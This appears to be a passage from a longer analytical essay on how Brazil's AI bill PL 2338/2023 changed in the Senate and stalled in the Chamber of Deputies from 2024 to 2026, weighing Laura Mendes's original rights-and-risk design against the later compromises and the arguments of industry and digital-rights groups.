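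Regulators also kept the power to add high-risk uses. In 2022 Mendes had told the jurists that the list was not illustrative. According to Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), Gomes now called it open and illustrative, partly because unlisted high-risk uses would otherwise have an unfair competitive advantage. In return, he strengthened the regulators' duty to give reasons. Some entries became more precise. The health entry had been loose enough to cover appointment software, but it now covers systems that assist diagnosis and medical procedures where the risk to health is significant. Credit scoring, one of Mendes's own examples of a riskier system, no longer appears by name in Zanatta and Rielli's list, although lenders might still fall under "essential" private services.

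Making the preliminary assessment voluntary did more damage. Gomes described this change as a concession to economic freedom. A high-risk system is still high-risk under the law, but the company need not check whether its system falls into that category, and a regulator may have no record to inspect until someone has been harmed. Companies can use the assessment to show compliance, which gives them a reason to do it voluntarily, but the most careless companies are the least likely to do so.

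Narrowing the rights hurts her design more, because some of them no longer make up for gaps in the risk list. Pacheco still calls the result a law based on rights and risks, and everyone keeps the right to know they are dealing with AI, along with privacy and protection from discrimination. But explanation, contestation and human review, which are some of the most useful rights, now depend on the risk category. The job applicant whose email a spam filter silently deleted could contest the outcome under the original bill, but probably not under the new text.

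The Senate also dropped the jurists' two-track liability rule, the change that Mulholland regrets. The music industry body Pro-Música Brasil (2024) had instead asked senators to make AI developers strictly liable and to put the burden of proof on them in every case. Zanatta and Rielli say that the liability rules "were also maintained", but they were comparing the November and December 2024 versions. Without the two-track rule, a high-risk classification no longer automatically triggers strict liability in cases outside consumer law, and victims may have to persuade a court that the civil code's rule on risky activities applies.

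The senators added two of the bans that Azevedo and colleagues had requested, on autonomous weapons and on predicting crimes from people's traits or past behaviour. Yet the high-risk list still allows administrative authorities to predict violations by profiling individuals, which is hard to reconcile with the ban on predicting crimes.

The Senate's version of the bill widened the permissions for live facial recognition, the use Mendes had chosen as her gravest example. Police who are pursuing a crime in progress now notify a judge immediately instead of asking first, which removes the contradiction Azevedo and colleagues had found. The exceptions have grown to include recapturing fugitives and carrying out arrest warrants, and to find one wanted person in a crowd, a camera has to scan everybody. Zanatta and Rielli mention no requirement for a separate federal law, which had been the filed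 bill's main restriction.

### Additions from outside her design

The committee gave Mendes and Kira part of what they wanted on generative AI. Developers of general-purpose and generative systems with systemic risk, meaning the potential for significant harm to individual and social rights, must write technical documentation and instructions that companies further down the chain can understand. This helps address the lack of information that companies face when they adapt foundation models. Synthetic content must also carry an identifier.

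Maranhão got guidelines on research funding, public-private partnerships and sustainable data centres. *PL 2338/2023* (2024), a presentation from CGI.br, Brazil's internet steering committee, shows that by July 2024 the bill's first article also listed stimulating "responsible innovation" (translated) among its aims. These provisions partly address his complaint, but Zanatta and Rielli describe only policy directions, with no dedicated budget. Gomes rejected a proposal for duty-free zones for AI data centres because it might harm Brazilian equipment makers.

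Mendes had not discussed copyright in her speech, and Maranhão had advised leaving the authorship of AI-generated works to the courts. The Senate instead took up the use of protected works to train AI. Developers would have to publish a summary of the protected works they use and pay rights holders, who could also refuse certain uses. Research bodies, libraries and museums would be exempt if they had lawful access and no commercial purpose. Dozens of well-known artists, including Caetano Veloso and Fernanda Torres, signed a letter supporting the provisions. Senator Marcos Rogério agreed with the aim but argued that the rules belonged in copyright law. The provisions affected her design mainly politically, by bringing the bill famous supporters who had no particular stake in risk categories.

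Workers did less well because Gomes, at the CNI's request, removed rules on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in impact assessments, leaving guidelines for future policy. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) called this a setback but backed the bill. Bioni founded that organisation, and Zanatta and Rielli wrote their broadly favourable analysis for it, so neither the note nor the analysis is an independent assessment of the jurists' work.

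### The deal over information integrity

The last dispute was about online speech. Gomes's November text had classed the AI used by internet applications as high-risk and let regulators consider threats to reliable information and the democratic process when adding uses to that category. It also required developers of generative AI to deal with foreseeable risks to fundamental rights and information integrity before selling their systems.

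Rogério objected that no one could be trusted to decide which information had integrity, and warned of a "ministry of truth" (translated). Senator Humberto Costa answered that the provisions concerned the companies producing AI, and that someone who pays a system for an article should get accurate information. Costa's point is persuasive for a chatbot that invents facts, but it does not address Rogério's worry about a regulator supervising what social networks recommend.

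The government and the opposition reached a deal, Brasil de Fato reported, and Gomes removed all three provisions so that the committee could approve the bill without a recorded vote. He also added an article that leaves the regulation of online content that affects free expression, including AI used for moderation and recommendation, to separate legislation.

The deleted provisions had been added in 2024, so removing them mostly restored the jurists' version of the bill. The new article goes further, because it stops regulators from later using their general powers to regulate recommendation systems, which would now require a second statute. Mendes had warned about voter manipulation in October 2023, and her essay had pointed out that Brazil had no platform law to fill the gap.

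Senators asked for more time to read the text, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado deixa votação de projeto que regulamenta inteligência artificial para próxima semana* (2024). The plenary voted on 10 December, again without recording individual votes. Three senators, Hamilton Mourão, Cleitinho and Eduardo Girão, declared their opposition to the bill, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs*. The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025.

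## Her case to the Chamber of Deputies, 2025 and 2026

Hugo Motta, president of the Chamber of Deputies, created a special committee for the bill in April 2025. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025) gave it 33 full members, plus a seat that rotates among parties otherwise left out. Luísa Canziani would chair it and Aguinaldo Ribeiro would be rapporteur, according to Congresso em Foco's *Regulação da IA avança* (2025). The committee began work on 20 May.

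In July 2025, Mendes, Bruno Bioni and Virgílio Almeida published *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA* ("Brazil should not copy Europe or Texas to regulate AI"; Bioni, Mendes and Almeida, 2025) in the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo. They asked the Chamber to improve the Senate's text and build on it. They also wanted Brazil to position itself quickly in the AI race, although Almeida had worried in 2022 that the country was legislating too fast.

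### Between Brussels and Texas

The article opens with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asking the US Congress in 2023 for extensive preventive regulation and an agency to license AI models. Two years later the industry's message in Washington was very different, which the three attributed partly to its new closeness to the Trump government. They called the idea that regulation kills innovation a fallacy. They argued that the bill would encourage responsible innovation by giving companies legal certainty, provided the state also funded science and technology.

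They denied that the bill copied the EU's AI Act, which they described as a prescriptive tome of more than 200 pages that was likely to go out of date. They wrote that Europe had centralised supervision, with an AI Office in Brussels and a new national agency in Spain, while Brazil would rely on its existing regulators, coordinated by the ANPD. They also cited Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, on the risk that rigid rules set in advance were making Europe less competitive.

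They are right that the bill is not a copy of the AI Act, but they overstate the contrast over supervision. The AI Act lets each member state designate existing authorities, so Spain did not have to create a new agency. In their 2023 essay, Mendes and Kira relied instead on the bill's enforceable rights and civil liability rules. The Senate then cut back both, which may be why the July article hardly uses them. The bill's duty to pay for copyrighted training material, which the AI Act does not contain, would have been a better example of its originality.

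Bioni and colleagues compared two systems to show how duties grow with risk. A system that automates irrigation and fertiliser on a farm would need neither explainability nor an impact assessment, while one that decides who gets social assistance would have to meet much stronger requirements. This is a fair description of the Senate's text, but under the draft Mendes presented in 2022, anyone affected by any AI system could ask for an explanation, including a tenant farmer whose field the system left dry. By using the irrigation example, Bioni and colleagues therefore accept one of the Senate's largest cuts to her design without mentioning it.

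Their other example was Pix, the instant payment system that Brazil's central bank launched in 2020. They wrote that Pix grew out of a strongly regulated sector through collaboration between the central bank and financial institutions, and that the bill follows the same logic with co-regulation and regulatory sandboxes. Pix does show that strict rules and a very successful product can go together, but the central bank built and runs Pix itself, and it made the largest banks join. The ANPD would have no comparable product to offer. It also did not need the law to start a sandbox. By March 2026 it was already supervising trials by three companies, one of which makes medical AI (TozziniFreire, *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation*, 2026).

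### The attack on Goiás

The "Texas" in the title is Goiás, a state in central Brazil whose AI law some people were promoting as an alternative to the federal bill. Mendes and her co-authors objected that the law concentrates on the rights of developers and operators instead of those of the people affected, and that it devotes two chapters to attracting data centres. They added that it implies simpler environmental rules but does not clearly reserve computing capacity for Brazilian industry or universities. A unit under the state's government secretariat would enforce the law, and they feared political interference there. They argued that applying such a law nationally would leave Brazil exporting data and natural resources and importing systems unsuited to its people.

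Part of this criticism is hard on a state legislature. Brazil's constitution reserves civil law and data protection for the federal level, so Goiás could not have enacted much of PL 2338/2023's content on rights and liability. Congress does not face that limit, and the objection to copying the Goiás law nationally still stands.

One of their criticisms also applies to Mendes's own 2022 draft, which would have allowed a department of a ministry to enforce the law. Another applies to the Senate's text. The three cited faulty facial recognition in Goiás as a sign of what deregulation brings, but that text would let police scan crowds for fugitives. The digital-rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, in its pamphlet for the committee, thought the text's exceptions would legalise much of the live facial recognition already in use in Brazil.

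### How much of the bill is "ex post"

Surprisingly, the article claims that Brazil would regulate uses of AI "ex post", while Europe regulates them in advance. In May 2022, Mendes had called for ex ante instruments as well as compensation after the event.

Much of the Senate's text applies before anyone has been harmed. Its Article 13, reprinted in Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA*, bans companies from even developing certain systems. Developers must also take measures to stop people from using their other systems for the banned purposes. High-risk systems need an impact assessment, and the welfare system in the July article is meant to have one. The assessment would be of little use if the agency did it only after turning claimants away.

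Some of the text supports the claim. Article 12 makes the preliminary assessment optional. The bill also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, although this is hard to reconcile with its ban on developing some systems. Sector regulators would later write much of the detail for the uses they know. The three used the word *diferida* (deferred) beside "ex post", and may have chiefly meant this later rulemaking. But deferred rules can still impose duties that companies must meet before launch.

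"Less prescriptive" is a fairer description, with exceptions. The senators left many technical questions to regulators but set detailed rules for live facial recognition. To use it in a criminal investigation, police need a judge's reasoned authorisation in advance and reasonable evidence that the suspect took part. They must also have no other means of proof, and the offence cannot be a minor one. The bill's short length is also a poor guide to how much companies will eventually have to read, because each sector regulator can add its own rules. The Senate did fix a weakness in the jurists' draft here, by allowing regulators that add a high-risk use to provide a transition period and the affected businesses to give their views.

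### Five requests to the deputies

Bioni and colleagues ended with five improvements they wanted from the Chamber:

- shared "data spaces", with common technical standards, for training AI;
- a stronger role for Cade, Brazil's competition authority, against monopolistic practices;
- money for digital literacy and for licensing protected works;
- support for open AI systems and for public-interest projects that serve industrial policy;
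- a compulsory periodic review of the national AI plan.

These requests largely address Juliano Maranhão's complaint, made in 2022 and 2023, that the jurists' draft neglected investment. None of them would restore the parts of Mendes's design that the Senate removed, such as the compulsory preliminary assessment, the wider right to explanation and strict liability for high-risk systems.

She still wanted rights and risk categories in one law, with a coordinator above the sector regulators, but her argument for this design had changed. In October 2023 she spoke mainly about people harmed by biased systems. In July 2025 she and her co-authors wrote mostly about sovereignty, competitiveness and Brazil's place in the world economy. They cited the economist Daron Acemoglu for the view that technology brings general prosperity only when rules affirm people's rights.

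The most likely explanation is the audience. In 2025 the bill's survival depended on deputies who worried about investment, and defending the Senate's compromise may have seemed safer than reopening it. But the text has three authors, so it does not establish how far Mendes herself had come to accept the cuts. It also predates the government's own AI bill, described below, and the delays of 2026.

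### Industry on cost and certainty

Companies mainly complained that they could not tell what the law would require of them. Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026), a São Paulo business paper, argued in May that a law meant to provide predictability could create uncertainty if the Chamber left the text unchanged. In its presentation *Conceitos de IA e Modelos de Regulação* (2025), Brasscom, an association of technology companies, asked deputies to consider models other than Europe's.

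The bill gives them grounds for this. A high-risk list that regulators may extend, or standards that do not exist yet, are harder for a firm to budget for than a strict rule it has already read. Sector authorities could also decide when to simplify or waive the preliminary assessment, so a small company selling the same fraud-detection tool to a bank and a telephone operator might get two different answers and need a lawyer for each. Large foreign suppliers could afford these costs far more easily than their Brazilian competitors, so a law meant to protect sovereignty could strengthen the foreign companies Brazil depends on.

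*Privacidade em Pauta*, a guide to the Senate's text by FIEMG, the industry federation of Minas Gerais, is less hostile than this. Its introduction blames legal uncertainty on the lack of an AI law. In the chapter on rights, Hortência Ricarte wrote that human review of every automated decision could be costly and complex, which in her view justified limiting it to high-risk systems, as the senators had done. She did not estimate the cost, and she admitted that systems outside the high-risk category can also affect people significantly.

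Ricarte also pointed out that, whatever Congress does, Article 20 of the LGPD lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing of their personal data. This might help the job applicant whose email a spam filter deleted, if she learned of the deletion, but the LGPD does not require that a person conduct the review.

The July article partly responds to this. The three wrote that using existing agencies would tend to lower transaction costs over time and soften the law's impact. They gave no figures either, and later savings would do little to help a start-up in its first year.

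Their better argument is that Brazil is getting sector rules anyway, with no one to coordinate them. A Federal Council of Medicine resolution, in force since 26 August 2026, leaves final decisions to doctors and forbids AI systems from giving patients a diagnosis directly. The telecoms regulator Anatel has made eight principles binding on operators, including non-discrimination and explainability. TozziniFreire, a law firm that advises companies on such rules, calls the result fragmented. Recruitment has no regulator of its own, so a rejected job applicant lacks the kind of specific protection a patient has. This supports the case Mendes made in 2023 for a central authority.

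### Digital-rights groups on lost protections

Coalizão Direitos na Rede accepts risk-based regulation but thinks the Senate weakened it. It wants the preliminary assessment to be compulsory again, with a simpler version for small firms. The coalition argues that this would not hold back innovation because the bill already exempts research and testing. The argument is largely convincing, since a company about to sell a product should know whether the law treats that product as dangerous, and a short form would cost little compared with the penalties for getting this wrong.

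The coalition also objects to the phrase "with the purpose of" (translated), which opens several bans, because a regulator would have to prove what a developer intended. A tool that can generate images of child sexual abuse would escape the ban if nobody had built it for that purpose. The objection is sound for the ban itself, but the same article obliges developers to take measures against such uses, so the maker of a general image generator would still have some responsibility.

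The coalition wants a complete ban on live facial recognition for public security. It calls the Senate's exceptions a legal limbo because the text does not specify which risk level or governance rules apply to police who use them. The text requires necessity, proportionality, judicial control and an official's review of each match, but it leaves unclear whether the police must also carry out an impact assessment, the duty most likely to reveal a system that misidentifies black people.

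The coalition also wants credit scoring returned to the high-risk list, because people wrongly refused credit can lose access to much else. It would add large platforms' recommendation systems to that list. It would also ban emotion recognition, which the bill treats as high-risk, because facial expressions are poor evidence of feelings.

Mendes had herself used credit scoring as an example of a riskier system in 2023, and had regretted the lack of rules for platforms. The July article addresses none of these points. It says that debate in the Senate improved the bill, and praises the result as a genuine conciliation. The compromise may be good politics, but it gives the people she had spoken for in 2023 fewer rights than her draft did, and the article doesn't explain why she thought the exchange worthwhile.

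Courts have dealt with part of the platform problem. In the Inter-American Dialogue's *Q&A with Natalia Paiva*, Paiva cites a Brazilian electoral court resolution that bans deepfakes and requires labels on AI-generated content, and a June 2025 Supreme Court ruling that made platforms more accountable. These measures address the voter manipulation Mendes warned of in 2023 more directly than PL 2338/2023 does.

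### Whether enforcement would respond to conduct

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed the theory of responsive regulation, in which penalties follow only if cooperation fails. Oliveira Neto's dissertation had found that PL 2338/2023 fully fit this model. Dalmoro (2025), who works for the Senate, concluded in *Atuação parlamentar e a Teoria da Regulação Responsiva na Regulação da IA* that the senators then moved the text away from responsive regulation. He used text-analysis software to compare how often selected terms occurred, and which appeared together, in four versions, from Pacheco's bill to the one the plenary passed.

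Both findings can be right, since the first concerns the bill's design and the second concerns the direction of change. However, word patterns only indirectly measure how a law would work. The Senate's version of Article 12, for example, rewards cooperation without using the theory's vocabulary. A company that voluntarily assesses its system may receive more favourable treatment from regulators, including priority in conformity checks.

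Mendes and her co-authors did not discuss the theory, but they described the bill as co-regulation, which implies that they saw this kind of cooperation in it. The Senate made escalation harder, because without a compulsory assessment a regulator may not know which careless companies have high-risk systems.

### A committee without a report

The special committee counted 12 meetings between May and September 2025 as public hearings, including a first meeting to settle its work plan. Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025) classified the outside speakers at the other 11 in *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*. Companies and business groups made up 33.1 per cent of these speakers, government 27.7 per cent, civil society 21.6 per cent and the technical and scientific community 15 per cent. Civil society had no speakers at the three August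 hearings on competitiveness, infrastructure and sandboxes.

Rodrigues and colleagues concluded that the hearings pointed to a Brazilian path between American self-regulation and Europe's centralised model. That is almost exactly the July article's thesis, and Bioni co-directs the organisation that published their study. Their list of unresolved questions is more informative, and shows that speakers still disagreed about how to define AI, how to grade risk, whether to regulate foundation models or only the systems built on them, and whether to create a new regulator. The risk categories at the centre of Mendes's draft were open again almost three years after she presented it.

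Some deputies thought the bill was out of date. They told Correio Braziliense (*País segue na retaguarda da IA*, 2025) that generative AI had already arrived when the text reached the Chamber and had completely changed the earlier view of the subject. This criticism is unfair to the Senate, which had added duties for generative and general-purpose models in 2024.

In December 2025 the government sent Congress a complementary bill to establish the SIA, the system of regulators, and to name the ANPD formally as its coordinator. Under Brazil's constitution, only the president can introduce bills that give federal agencies new functions, so a separate bill from the government would protect the system from a legal challenge. The Presidência da República's *Mensagem 1.845* (2025), sent with the bill, also provides for guidelines to reduce harm to workers and for public-interest AI projects that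 serve industrial policy, which is close to the fourth request in the July article.

Motta and Ribeiro agreed that Ribeiro would present his report on 19 May 2026 and that the full Chamber would vote on 27 May, but neither happened. On 9 June Motta ruled out a vote that week. He said that Ribeiro had not finished the report, that other business was blocking the agenda, and that the Chamber first needed to talk to the Senate, which will decide on any changes (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*).

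Ribeiro did decide that month to keep tax and other incentives for data centres out of the AI bill, though he wanted Congress to give them priority (Sobreira, 2026, *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*). This kept PL 2338/2023 further from the Goiás approach that Mendes had attacked.

The Chamber's science and technology committee approved a separate bill on consumers' rights in AI. It would require audits for algorithmic discrimination and entitle consumers to human review of automated decisions, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). If it became law, it could restore to consumers some of the protections that the Senate had removed for everyone affected by systems outside the high-risk category.

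By 21 August Ribeiro had still not presented his report, so the Chamber had no official alternative to the Senate's treatment of risk. Disputed provisions and the approaching elections had stalled the bill, and no date was set for the vote. On 1 October, three days before the first round of the elections, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported that the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached to it.
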